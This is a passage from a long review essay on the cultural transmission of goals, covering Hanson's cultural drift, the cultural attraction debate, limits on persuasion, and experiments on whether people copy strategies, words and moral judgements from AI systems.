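Interviews in Africa cited by Newson and colleagues support part of this. Most people said it was "fearful" to die without children, and they thought it risky to limit a family because all the children might die. Families rarely lost all their children, but people remembered it for a long time when one did. Inglehart's account also predicts that birth rates will fall after death rates do, since people have to grow up in safer conditions first. Birth rates did fall later, but models in which education speeds up social learning produce the same delay.

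The Amish are also hard for Inglehart to explain, since they live securely in a rich country and still have large families. Children rarely discover for themselves how dangerous the world is. They learn it partly from what their parents fear, so his account may depend on social learning after all. Researchers could separate the effects of security and social learning by comparing people who grew up equally secure but learned from different adults.

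### Hanson's cultural drift

Hanson sees small families as a symptom of a wider problem he calls cultural drift. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultural evolution used to keep societies on course, and that the conditions for this have disappeared. He is concerned about norms, such as those about marriage, that people can't easily change alone because everyone around them enforces the same ones. He thinks culture still improves technology and business practices well, because individuals and firms can try something different and others can copy what works.

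In 1700, he says, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. War, famine and disease destroyed those whose norms served them badly, and neighbouring cultures replaced them. Nations then absorbed the peasant cultures, leaving a few hundred, and over the last century the world's elites have come to share much the same norms. Cultures now rarely die out, because people are richer, healthier and mostly at peace. But the world economy now doubles in less than 20 years, where it once took roughly a thousand, so norms have to adapt faster.

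The more independent cultures there are, the less likely it is that all of them will adopt a disastrous norm. Suppose each culture has a 50% chance of adopting one within a century. With ten independent cultures, the chance that all of them do so is about one in a thousand, compared with one in two if there is only one culture. Any cultures that avoid such a norm can replace or teach the rest.

In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson says that people now change culture on purpose, often through youth movements, without checking whether the changes will help a society last. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, he argues that a fast-changing world favours abstract goals, since specific ones go out of date, but that abstract goals are harder to copy accurately. For example, two people can agree much more easily on whether a neighbour kept the Sabbath than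 on whether she was true to herself.

Hanson uses "drift" for both the random change described earlier and predictable changes, such as people becoming lazier or less warlike once nothing selects against those traits. He told his interviewer that the term was tentative.

If current trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and decline, and innovation to stop. Groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews) would eventually take over, because they double in number about every 20 years. He puts the Amish at 400,000. At that rate, there would be about 410 million of them in 200 years and 13 billion in 300. If they doubled every 30 years instead, reaching 410 million would take 300 years.

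This forecast also depends on their children staying. Colleran describes a model by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist in which large families always become the norm eventually if children faithfully inherit their parents' preferences. Small families can persist if children can adopt preferences their parents lack and new ways of life with small families keep appearing. The Amish population has kept doubling for over a century, but as a tiny minority. Staying apart from the rest of society would be much harder if they became the majority.

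Hanson's account of the past is also difficult to check. He writes that neighbours quickly replaced cultures that went wrong, but the estimate by Soltis, Boyd and Richerson suggests that this usually took many centuries. That might have been fast enough when conditions changed over a thousand years, but many harmful norms would have lasted a long time. Hanson also cites drug addiction, overregulation and excessive spending on education as evidence that culture has gone wrong today. Some of these may be serious problems, but to count them as maladaptive, he would have to show that they reduce survival or reproduction.

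*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by his interviewer, calls the prediction about innovation the weakest part of the argument. Hanson bases it on models by economists including Charles Jones, who said his results were not a forecast. Boyd thinks science now depends less on population size than village inventions once did, because universities and other institutions organise it. He would worry if the population fell to 100,000. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep the economy growing, but thinks it would add to selection among cultures only if AI systems evolved cultures of their own.

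### Maladaptive, but for whom?

A woman with one child and a career she loves may have a very good life, and her work may help many other people. When biologists call her goal maladaptive, they are predicting how many descendants she will have, which doesn't mean she has chosen badly.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a related objection. Hanson asks people to look at their culture from outside, but he specifically fears that the world will become less liberal and lose much of what it has created. Those are losses by his own culture's standards. From outside, the Amish replacing everyone else would look like selection working as it should. If he is worried that liberal societies may shrink while illiberal ones grow, he could say so without a theory of cultural evolution.

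Hanson answers that "maladaptive lineages go away", so people who want to achieve anything through their distant descendants need those descendants to exist. This gives these people a reason to care about birth rates, but many goals don't depend on descendants. Someone who wants to cure a disease needs only to find the cure, or to teach others who will keep looking.

Goals can also outlast the families of those who hold them, as the example of parents and teachers shows. The career goal settles at about 42% of the population, even though career-minded couples have half as many children as others. The population shrinks only because the other couples have just two children. If they had three and career-minded couples averaged one and a half, the career goal would settle at the same share while the population grew.

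## Do learners copy goals, or rebuild them to suit themselves?

Most of the models described so far assume that a goal reaches the learner unchanged. In these models, a villager who wants to move to the city passes on exactly that wish. Dan Sperber, the leading figure of the "Paris school", thinks this misdescribes how people learn. Learners can't observe a role model's goals directly, so they see a few actions, hear a few remarks and work out the rest for themselves.

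In *Cultural Attractors*, Claidière and Sperber (2024) write that learners build a version of what they observe "adapted to their own interests". If people share interests and circumstances, they tend to alter what they learn in the same direction, and their versions cluster around certain forms. Such a cluster is called a cultural attractor, and the tendency to change towards it is called cultural attraction.

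### An ambition changes hands

Suppose the aunt who grows chilies wants to win the district prize because her late father used to win it. Her niece, who never knew him, sees her get up early, take notes on seeds and receive congratulations, and comes to want to be known as the best grower in the district. The niece's school friend, who helps on the plot, notices that buyers come to the aunt first and treat her with respect, and he decides he wants a business that people respect. His younger brother, who has no interest in chilies, watches the customers and wants a busy shop of his own, selling phones.

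Each learner kept what made sense to them and filled in the rest. The changes all led away from one family's memories and towards money and respect, which almost anyone can understand wanting, so they weren't random errors. They weren't the result of selection either, because nobody compared two goals and chose the better one. A second chain that began with a neighbour growing flowers for the church might also have ended in a shop.

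A goal can be common and stable in a population even if individuals copy it badly. Suppose each learner copies a role model's goal intact 70% of the time and otherwise rebuilds it, and 80% of rebuilt goals become a wish for respect, whatever they were before. If nobody wants respect at the start, about two thirds of people will want it after five rounds of learning, and the share will settle at 80%. If learners rebuilt only 3% of goals, the share would still settle at 80%, but much more slowly.

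The pull can also come from outside the mind. Claidière and Sperber point out that dry stone walls are similar around the world partly because gravity and the available stones limit what a builder can do. Nettle and Heintz, in *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, note that chairs in Japan are lower than European ones, so people sit lower without having learned to from others. The younger brother likewise wanted a shop in a district full of customers, but he might have wanted a seat on the council if he had been somewhere without a market.

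Attraction is easy to confuse with content bias. A storyteller with a content bias hears two versions of a folktale and retells the more memorable one. In attraction, she hears only one version, and her memory changes it into a more memorable one. *Culture without copying or selection* explains that content bias affects which content people pass on, while attraction affects how they change it. Claidière and Sperber accept that memory may contribute to both processes.

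### How a weak preference can win

Acerbi and de Courson (2025), in *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture*, calculated what happens when people influence one another but also lean slightly towards one option on their own. For a choice between two goals, they added a term to the formula for conformist bias:

p′ = p + D × p(1 − p)(2p − 1) + α(1 − p)

Here α is the chance, in each round, that someone who lacks the favoured goal adopts it without any social influence. The new term can introduce the goal when nobody holds it yet, which a content bias that only affects whom people copy cannot do, because there is nobody to copy the goal from.

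When conformity is at its maximum (D = 1), the favoured goal always takes over if α is above 1/8. If α is lower and most people start with the other goal, the favoured one can stay stuck below a quarter of the population. The formula implies that weaker conformity lowers the threshold to D/8, which is 1/16 when D is 0.5.

In the earlier example of a village where 40% of people wanted to move to the city, conformity with D at 0.5 almost eliminated that wish after ten rounds. If 2% of those who don't want to move change their minds on their own each round, the wish still declines, but it survives in about 4% of people. If 5% do, the wish spreads to everyone. A small change in what individuals prefer can therefore cause a sudden change in what a population wants.

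A weak preference could lose in only one of the four cases, conformity between two options. Two of the other cases involved goals that vary by degree, such as how large a house to want. Learners who move towards the average of the people they observe become more alike, but they don't shift the average. If their own preferences also move them 2% of the remaining distance to the preferred size in each round, the average gets halfway there in about 34 rounds, however strongly people influence one another.

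The fourth case was prestige bias, the tendency to copy prestigious people. Acerbi and de Courson assumed that prestigious people are no more likely than others to hold the favoured goal, so copying them makes its popularity fluctuate without pushing it either way. The goal can't disappear for good, because people keep taking it up on their own, and eventually a fluctuation spreads it to everyone. Stronger prestige bias makes the fluctuations larger, so this happens sooner. In Egozi and Ram's model, by contrast, a better variant that started with one person usually died out, because nobody reinvented it.

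The assumption about prestige is crucial. Suppose half of all copying goes to a prestigious tenth of the village, and in every generation 80% of that tenth want to move to the city. Copying alone eventually brings the share of the whole village that wants to move to 80%. If, in each generation, 2% of those who would have wanted to move decide on their own to stay, the share settles at about 77%. The weak preference has little effect because prestige now also pushes steadily in one direction.

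Acerbi and de Courson expect that prestigious people have better traits than average. They think this strengthens their case, because people's own judgements would then be guiding the copying. That is plausible for hunting techniques, but less so for career-minded teachers, who influence their pupils because of their job, whether or not the pupils would have found a career appealing by themselves.

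Acerbi and de Courson also assume that everyone has the same preference and that it never changes. *Endogenizing Cultural Preferences*, a blog post, criticises the model for taking preferences as given. This simplification is reasonable for one of their examples, preferring pizza to boiled spinach, but with ambitions, the preferences are much of what needs explaining.

Experiments give the general idea some support. Stubbersfield (2022) reports that when researchers study content biases together with biases about whom to copy, content matters as much or more. One content bias in his review favours slightly counterintuitive ideas, such as a talking wolf. But adopting an ambition usually requires people to give something up, unlike retelling a story about a wolf.

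### Why accept a goal that serves someone else?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are harder to influence than most theories of persuasion imply. Believing whatever others say is beneficial only if their interests match one's own, as they largely do among bees in a hive. People's interests seldom match that closely, so our ancestors needed to be wary, even of majorities and charismatic leaders.

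Mercier (2017) criticizes the "dominant ideology thesis", the idea that subordinate groups absorb values that serve their rulers. He notes that scholars have used it to explain why people at the bottom of the Indian caste system accepted the system. He thinks such explanations greatly overstate how gullible people are. His argument suggests that if a landowner tells his tenants to value contentment over money, they will agree politely but still want more money. One could test this by seeing what they ask for once he can no longer evict them.

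In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Mercier agreed that people are closer to stubborn than to gullible, especially when they can't argue back. He accepts that advertising can sway a choice between almost identical products, such as two brands of toothpaste, but this does the buyer little harm. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that others have exaggerated human gullibility, but objects that if people respond to minor cues, someone can exploit them. A poster might sway a student who can't decide between nursing and teaching as easily as an ad sways a shopper, and the student might then spend 40 years in the job.

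A wary person also has less to check a message against when it proposes a new final goal, because she can compare the goal only with other things she wants. Her wariness should therefore protect her well from a goal that obviously conflicts with those things, but less well from one whose bad effects appear years later.

The anthropologist Manvir Singh gives people's existing wants an even larger role in *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold* (2025). He argues that people everywhere have similar ends, such as healing illness, explaining misfortune, calming infants and getting others to cooperate, and that they invent, adjust and keep whatever seems to serve them. As a result, societies repeatedly develop shamans, dance songs and systems of justice. Singh expects that people with no culture, placed in an empty habitat, would eventually produce most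 of these traditions.

Singh calls the process subjective selection because a method only has to seem to work. A shaman, for example, need not cure anyone as long as people think he might. If Singh is right, much of what looks like the spread of new goals is the spread of new methods for reaching old ones.

*Subjective selection needs socially transmitted goals and culturally evolving problems*, a commentary on Singh's article, argues that people also construct goals, pass them on and build on them over time. Calming infants is presumably an ancient goal, but winning tenure is a recent one. Singh could answer that tenure serves an old wish for security or status. But one can find some old wish behind almost any ambition, so this answer risks making the theory hard to refute.

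### Goals as filters

Goals that people have learned can also influence what they learn next. In *The dynamics of cultural systems*, Jansson (2026) proposes that people judge a new idea by how well it fits what they already believe and want. People who understand the subject can judge the idea itself, while others judge its source, perhaps by whether that person seems to share their values. Any idea they accept then affects how they judge the next one.

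Jansson counts goals among the "regulatory traits", which people learn socially and which affect their later learning. Hunger explains why a person looks for food, but not why she spends hours making a soufflé. Once she wants to make a good soufflé, she notices different books, seeks out different people and accepts criticism from a pastry chef that she would once have ignored.

This means the order of learning matters. Suppose a girl hears about two conflicting ambitions, farming and city life. She has a 60% chance of adopting an ambition if she doesn't already hold its rival, and a 10% chance if she does. If she hears about farming first, she has a 60% chance of taking it up but only a 30% chance of taking up city life. If she hears about city life first, the chances are reversed. Two sisters who heard the same advice from the same people, but in a different order, could end up wanting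 different things.

Filters could produce attraction even if no preference is universal. People who already share a goal would rebuild new goals in similar ways, while people in another town who started with a different goal would rebuild them differently. Jansson's chapter is theoretical, and its examples do not test this idea. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning people to take up one of two hobbies and recording, a year later, whose advice they seek on unrelated matters.

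### Are the habits of copying learned too?

Henrich holds that natural selection favoured genes for brains that are good at learning from others, and that this produced tendencies such as success bias and conformist bias. Clarke and Heyes (2017) doubt this in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, a review of his book *The Secret of Our Success*. They point out that a range of other animals show the same biases. Older individuals are bigger, majorities fill more of an animal's view, and successful individuals are often close to food, which all attract attention. Animals learn more from what they attend to.

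Chellappoo explains much selective copying by ordinary reasoning rather than a special bias. Clarke and Heyes also see little need for such a bias, but they rely on processes simpler than reasoning. For example, in the experiment where preschoolers copied the woman whom bystanders had watched, the bystanders may just have led the children to look at her more.

Heyes proposes that the more sophisticated habits of social learning are "cognitive gadgets", which children acquire from the people around them. Henrich, too, writes that we "culturally learn from whom to learn". Useful learned habits don't always become inborn, because a good enough cultural solution can remove the selection pressure for a genetic one. Clarke and Heyes give the example of cheese and yoghurt, which contain little lactose, so people who had learned to make them had less need of genes for digesting milk.

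If the habits are learned, one society can teach children to look to their grandparents and another to look to celebrities, and either habit can change within a generation. A bias that appears before the age of five could still be learned, since children have learned a great deal by then.

### Copying and rebuilding together

In 2002, Henrich and Boyd replied to Sperber, accepting that learners rebuild what they observe but showing that selection can still matter. According to Acerbi and de Courson, Henrich and Boyd's model had two attractors (forms that learners' versions tend towards), and social influence fully determined the outcome because it consistently favoured one of them. Similarly, if learners turned every ambition they met into a wish for either wealth or respect, the example of prestigious people could determine which of the two prevailed.

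In 2007 Claidière and Sperber answered with a model in which social influence and learners' own preferences pulled the population towards different points. Where it ended up depended on which pull was stronger. Neither model shows how strong the two pulls are for any real goal.

Researchers now disagree mostly about how much copying and rebuilding each matter. *What are cultural attractors?* describes a consensus that a full account needs both. Scott-Phillips, in *A simple (experimental) demonstration that cultural evolution is not replicative, but reconstructive*, says that both schools accept that rebuilding happens but disagree about its importance. Heyes (2018), in *Enquire within*, suggests distinguishing copying from rebuilding by whether the thinking involved is fast and automatic or slow and deliberate.

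The disagreement depends partly on how finely one divides what people learn. Jansson gives the example of a listener who forgets the red hood in *Little Red Riding Hood* but remembers the wolf and the disguise. The story as a whole has changed, but the listener has also selected some of its parts. The niece similarly kept the chilies and the admiration from her aunt's ambition and dropped the grandfather.

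### Goals that hurt, cost or make no difference

The two schools' predictions differ most for goals with little immediate appeal. If whom people copy matters most, an unpleasant taste or practice can last as long as admired people or the majority keep it up. If reconstruction matters most, learners should gradually soften or abandon it, unless something makes it appealing.

The taste for chili doesn't settle whether learners copy goals or rebuild them, because children come to enjoy the burn. Bloodletting is a more useful case, since repetition presumably didn't make it pleasant. Claidière and Sperber cite a 2015 study that attributes its cultural success to cognitive mechanisms all humans share. On that view, patients already wanted to get well and losing blood seemed a plausible way to do it, as Singh would expect. Doctors' prestige could also have spread the practice, but it wouldn't explain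 why societies without contact came up with it, if they did.

For arbitrary practices, such as whether to bow or shake hands, reconstruction gives people no reason to end up with the same one. Lasting differences between groups then need another explanation, such as conformity or the punishment of people who do things differently. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors, is predicted to sustain cultural variation* models traditions that people's shared biases would otherwise wear away, and favours punishment over conformity as the explanation. Norm reinforcement could also sustain costly goals, because a group that rewards sacrifice changes what is in a member's interest.

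Apprentice weavers are hard for both schools to explain. *The evolution of an ancient technology* found little sign that they choose whom or what to copy, particularly when learning technique, and their training is meant to reproduce the whole tradition with as few changes as possible. Goals may not spread the same way, because a weaver can show an apprentice every movement of her hands but not her reasons for wanting to weave.

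If Mercier is right, goals that require sacrifice should spread poorly, at least when learners notice the sacrifice and get nothing in return. This fits White's conclusion that watching a generous adult was not enough to make children give. The spread of small families may also be consistent with Mercier's argument, which is about interests that people can recognise and defend. A couple with one child will probably have fewer descendants, but few people count having many great-grandchildren among their interests, so the couple may have lost nothing they wanted.

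Copying and rebuilding may both have contributed to the fall in birth rates. Very different societies have moved towards about two children per family, which would make sense if many people weakly preferred fewer children once most survived and each cost more to raise. Copying would explain why the decline reached some neighbouring groups earlier than expected from their economies alone. The Amish still have large families, which suggests that a shared preference is not enough on its own, though there are other possible explanations.

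## Do people learn from AI systems as they learn from people?

Nearly every role model described so far has been a person. The exception was the self-propelled box. Seven-month-olds ignored its goal, but they reached for a toy that a woman had tried to reach. A chatbot is also a machine, but it answers questions, gives reasons and outperforms most people at many tasks, so adults might treat it more like the woman than the box.

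In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann, Henrich and colleagues (2023) argue that people already learn from chatbots as role models. They define machine culture as culture "mediated or generated by machines", and they think AI systems are changing variation, transmission and selection, the three conditions for culture to evolve.

An AI system adds variation when it produces something nobody had thought of. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go, and in the second game it played a move that it estimated a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Chatbots transmit what people have written by explaining it, much as a teacher would. They can also distort it, for instance when they edit a text from a community whose language was rare in their training data. Selection works in both directions, because recommendation systems determine which people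 and videos a user sees, and users choose which systems to keep using.

If the girl with the chili plot asks a chatbot what to do after school, it might suggest an ambition that nobody in her village has, explain one that her aunt never put into words, or mention three careers and leave out hundreds. The paper calls its list of these possible effects "tentative conjectures". It does not settle how far people's habits of copying one another extend to copying machines, and researchers have to test each habit separately.

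### Copying the highest scorer

Success bias is the easiest to test, because a machine can have a score just as a person can.

In the first experiment, reported in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022), Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues asked 177 people to find routes through small networks. Each move won or lost points, and participants had 15 seconds to make eight moves. People tend to avoid a large loss even when a larger gain would follow, and the researchers chose half of the networks so that this habit would lower their scores. Before choosing a route, each participant watched the route of the previous player in a chain of eight. In half of the chains, the second player was an algorithm much more likely than people to accept large losses.

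In the networks where avoiding losses was a mistake, the person who came straight after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than would otherwise be expected. The next person scored about 13 points more, which could be due to chance, and later players gained nothing.

Participants also copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from a person with an equally good score. Prejudice against machines can't explain the difference, because nobody told them which players were human. They seem to have disliked routes with large losses, since they also copied such routes less when a person had chosen them. This looks like cultural attraction, with each learner moving the route back towards what people find natural.

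Two of these researchers and five others later ran a larger experiment with 1,155 participants. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reported it as a preprint, and *Nature Communications* published it in 2026. Players made ten moves through a bigger network than before. A player who always took the largest immediate reward could score at most 2,000 points. The best strategy, which scored 2,650, was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach a part of the network where every move earned 400.

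The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the groups, three of the eight first-generation players were AI agents that had learned the task by trial and error on about a thousand practice networks. The human players in that generation had time to practise on only six. From the second generation on, participants saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and each chose one as a role model. They watched that player solve four networks, copied each solution and then tried the same network themselves. Participants knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

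Of the 600 people in the human-only groups, one found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the groups that started with AI agents, 90% of the second generation chose an agent as their role model, compared with the 37.5% expected by chance. The strategy lasted until the final generation in nine of these 15 groups and died out in the other six. Averaged over all 15, people in the final generation still scored about 229 points more than those in the human-only groups, although no AI agent had played since the first generation.

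Many of these people understood what they were doing. Between 30% and 50% of each generation wrote that a player had to accept losses on purpose, though they knew nobody in the next generation would read their notes.

A calculation with invented numbers suggests why the strategy lasted this time. Suppose that anyone who watches a player use the strategy has a 50% chance of learning it. In a chain where each person has one predecessor, the strategy has about a 6% chance of surviving four steps. In a group of eight where learners pick the best of five candidates, nearly everyone in the second generation has at least one AI agent among their candidates, so about four of them learn the strategy. Any five candidates from that generation then include at least one user, so about four people in the next generation learn it too. If learners picked role models at random, the average number of users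 would halve with each generation. In the researchers' simulation, the AI agents also made no lasting difference when learners chose at random.

The real groups did worse than this, since at those odds hardly any of the 15 would have lost the strategy. The two experiments also differed in other ways. In 2022 the researchers tuned the algorithm to play about as well as a person, while the agents in the later experiment played far better. The later participants also followed one role model through four networks, which may have made the general rule behind the moves easier to see. So we can't be sure that choosing a role model explains the different results. The researchers also used pilot studies to find a strategy that was hard for people to discover but possible for them to learn. The experiment therefore shows that a machine's discovery can last among people, but we can't use the nine groups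 out of 15 to estimate how often this happens elsewhere.

In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), Eisenmann is optimistic about the result. He says a machine's discovery can give people new skills if they can understand it, though people often ask whether AI will make humans more dependent.

Because the researchers hid who was human, the experiment doesn't show whether people would have copied players they knew to be machines. Professional Go players, however, knew that AlphaGo was a machine. *Machine culture* describes research in which a very strong Go program rated professionals' decisions. The quality of those decisions hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after AlphaGo's victory. Part of the improvement came from moves that resembled neither earlier human play nor AlphaGo's, so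 the players evidently learned from a machine and then built on what they had learned. They could also check whether a new move was good by seeing whether they won.

### When do people defer to a machine?

Prestige is harder to study because it depends on how other people treat the role model. Unlike a good hunter, a chatbot can teach any number of people at once, so its users don't need to flatter it or bring it presents. They also mostly talk to it in private, so a newcomer may know that millions of people use it but can't see which questions they trust it with.

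Research on whether people defer to AI advice has had mixed results. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of the best-known findings. Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people preferred an algorithm's predictions to other people's on tasks with objective answers. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people avoided an algorithm's advice even though its forecasts were better on average than people's. Other work suggests that this aversion is stronger when a task calls for subjective or moral judgement.

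These findings may be consistent if people respect machines for calculation but not for moral judgement, much as their respect for a footballer depends on whether they care about football. This evidence suggests that a teenager would be more willing to ask an AI system how to get into medical school than whether she should want to be a doctor. But Logg's and Dietvorst's experiments predate chatbots that can explain their advice and answer objections, so people may respond differently now.

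Someone who trusts an algorithm because it has been right before is relying on its success, so deferring to a machine is not necessarily prestige bias. A test of prestige bias would keep the advice and the track record the same and vary only how much other people appeared to respect the system.

AI systems can also influence whom people copy without being role models themselves. Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues argue in *Algorithm mediated social learning in online social networks* that platforms' algorithms hold people's attention by exploiting their attraction to prestigious information, among other kinds. According to *Machine culture*, the "who to follow" suggestions on Twitter (now X) disproportionately benefited users who were already the most popular.

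Recommendations could strengthen the effect of prestige in the earlier village example. If they raised the share of copying that goes to the prestigious tenth from half to 70%, the share of young people who want to move to the city would rise from 50% to 62%, even though the system never recommended the city to anyone.

### Six people or one machine

Venerina and colleagues, neuroscientists at the Russian bank Sberbank, adapted Asch's line-judging experiment to compare the influence of a human majority with that of an AI system. They gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some answered alone as a control group. For the others, the majority or the AI system answered 12 of the dilemmas in a way that most people would reject.

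One group joined a video call with six other people, who all worked for the researchers and gave identical answers. A second group heard recorded answers in a robotic voice, which they believed came from an AI system. A third group heard the same kind of voice add a sentence or two of justification, such as that a choice would save more lives. Everyone answered aloud and also filled in a private form.

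The researchers report that when the AI system gave reasons, it influenced people about as much as the six humans did, and clearly less when it gave none. But each group had only about 40 people, so the test could easily have missed a real difference between the humans and the AI system that gave reasons.

In the group that faced six people, 56% of spoken answers differed from what participants wrote on their private forms, compared with 2.6% for the AI system with reasons and 0.8% for the one without. Participants seem to have gone along with the human majority mostly in public. One person who had heard the AI system without reasons explained the difference by saying, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

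Venerina and colleagues conclude that participants who heard the AI system's reasons had really changed their moral judgements. That may be true, but the human majority never gave reasons, so the participants may have been responding to the arguments rather than to the fact that a machine made them. Mercier would expect people to respond to a good argument whoever made it. The experiment needed a fourth group, who heard a person give the same reasons, to test whether the source matters.

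The researchers' measure of conformity is also unclear. They describe an index of how far someone's answers were from the control group's, and count a small distance as strong conformity. But the AI system and the majority had been told to contradict the control group, so a small distance should mean weak conformity. Taken literally, their description would reverse the ranking of the three groups. The researchers may only have described the index badly, but their main result needs independent replication.

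Even if the result holds, it isn't evidence of conformist bias, because there was only one AI system and so no majority to follow. The results would be easier to compare with research on human majorities if participants saw answers from several independent AI systems and the researchers varied how many agreed.

### Picking up a chatbot's words

People can also learn from a role model without choosing to. Researchers have looked for this in people's vocabulary, because ChatGPT used words such as "delve" and "meticulous" much more often than people did.

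Written texts are poor evidence that people pick up words from chatbots, because a chatbot may have written the texts. One analysis cited in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) implies that people used a language model on at least 13.5% of 2024 biomedical abstracts in the database PubMed. Even if more of these abstracts contain "delve", the researchers may still never say it. Talks are only slightly better evidence. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that words typical of AI had become more common in both abstracts and presentations at machine-learning conferences, but the speakers may have been reading from a script that a chatbot helped write.

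Unscripted conversation is more convincing evidence. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, first posted in 2024 and since expanded, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed about 737,000 hours of podcasts, using software to screen out scripted speech. They estimated how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never come out by finding a mix of other words whose popularity had followed the same path as that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. They then compared "delve" with that mix after the release.

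Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than expected. The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, though in education it could be due to chance. The word became slightly less common in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common, though the evidence for an increase was clear for only 13 of them.

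The use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and later fell about 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 30% below it in business podcasts. The fall began around the time a newer version of ChatGPT became free and people started to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. If people dropped it because it had become embarrassing, they could reject what they had picked up once they noticed it. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than expected, perhaps because fewer people had noticed them.

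A smaller study by a separate team, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found a less dramatic change. It compared 22 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, about half from before 2022 and half from after. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six less common. The overall rise was moderate but statistically significant, while 87 synonyms showed no significant change overall. "Surpass" more than doubled in frequency, but "realm" and "crucial" declined.

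Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the rise. They took the same number of episodes from each podcast in both periods, but the Lex Fridman episodes got longer, and their share of the words rose from about 21% to 31%. If he and his guests use some of these words more than other speakers do, part of the rise could come from their larger share of the sample.

Podcasts can't show where a particular speaker learned a word, so Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, for example "mug" instead of "cup". When participants described the pictures themselves, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures for an imaginary human partner, with no chatbot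 present. They still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

Because the word each person heard was chosen at random, this is strong evidence that a short conversation with a chatbot can change how people speak, at least for a few minutes. But without a group that played with a human partner, we can't tell whether people learn words as readily from a chatbot as from a person. They may learn them more readily from a chatbot. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* cites research in which speakers matched their partner's words more closely when they believed the partner was a computer. They may have done this to help a partner they expected to understand less, rather than out of special respect for it.

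Learning from AI matters more if people can pick up opinions from it without noticing. According to Venerina and colleagues, Krügel and colleagues (2023) found that people tended to follow ChatGPT's advice on moral decisions and underestimated how much it had influenced them. If people can't tell that a chatbot has influenced them, their own reports will understate its influence.

AI writing assistants make this even harder to study. Suppose a student is writing an essay about whether her town should build a new road, and the assistant keeps suggesting sentences in favour. She accepts a few because they are well written, so the essay now supports the road, though she may not. Researchers would need to ask for her opinion later, without the assistant, and compare it with the opinions of students whose assistant had argued against the road. They should also ask again after a week or two, because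 she may at first feel she has to agree with an essay that has her name on it.

### A role model with nothing to lose

A chatbot can't make a credibility-enhancing display the way the landowner did when he gave away half his land. It can recommend a vow of poverty as fluently as a nun can, but it gives up nothing itself. If learners look for such displays, they should give a chatbot's praise of a hard life about as much weight as praise from someone who has never lived one.

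The lack of a display shouldn't matter much when learners can check the advice for themselves, as participants in the network experiments could by looking at the scores and Go players could by seeing who won. Displays matter for values and final goals, which have no score to check. We would therefore expect an AI system to be better at passing on methods than goals that require sacrifice.

People could also trust a machine more because it has nothing to lose. The tenants distrust the landowner because he profits from their contentment, whereas a chatbot doesn't seem to profit from what it tells people. Venerina and colleagues suggest that people may find AI recommendations more persuasive partly because human advisers can be self-interested. But the company that runs the chatbot also has interests, and a user who forgets this may trust the chatbot too much.

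Sympathy is the nearest thing to a display that *Machine culture* discusses. People have rated messages written by machines as more empathic than messages written by humans, but they may see the messages differently once they learn that a machine wrote them. One possible reason is that effort shows the writer cares, and a machine can produce in seconds a kind letter that would take a friend an hour. If this explanation is right, people do discount a machine's words because they take so little effort to produce. But the explanation concerns whether people feel cared for, not whether they adopt the writer's values.

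The moral dilemmas experiment hints at the opposite. In interviews, participants who had heard the AI system's reasons noted that it lacked empathy and couldn't sacrifice itself, yet by the researchers' measure this group conformed about as much as the group that faced six people. But those six people hadn't sacrificed anything either, so the experiment couldn't show how much a sacrifice would have increased conformity.

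White's experiments on generosity suggest a better design. Children or adults could hear the same appeal to give away their winnings from a person who gives away her own, a person who keeps hers, or an AI system that has no winnings to give. If displays matter, people should give the most in private after hearing the person who gives. If they gave more after hearing the AI system than after hearing the person who keeps her winnings, that would suggest that people mind hypocrisy more than a lack of sacrifice. The study might find no effect, though, since in White's experiments even a role model who gave had no clear effect on children who only watched.

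People can also supply the displays of commitment that an AI system can't. A chatbot might tell a user about a doctor who gave up a good salary to work in a poor district, and the user may admire the doctor regardless of the chatbot's assessment of him. The user may also have a friend who left his job to pursue a new goal after long conversations with an AI system. His sacrifice is evidence that he believes in the goal, wherever he got it.

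### What did the participants want?

The network players probably learned the AI agents' strategy only as a way to score points, even though their behavior fits the signs of goal learning set out earlier. They kept using the strategy after the agents had gone, applied it to networks they had never seen, and gave up points to follow it. But part of their pay depended on their score, so they had wanted a high score from the start, and they recovered the points they gave up within a few moves. Most of them would presumably have lost interest in the strategy if the researchers had stopped paying for points.

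The other experiments have even less to do with goals. A person who starts saying "mug" still wants the same coffee. Someone who comes to agree that it is right to sacrifice one life to save several has a new opinion, but her goals may not have changed.

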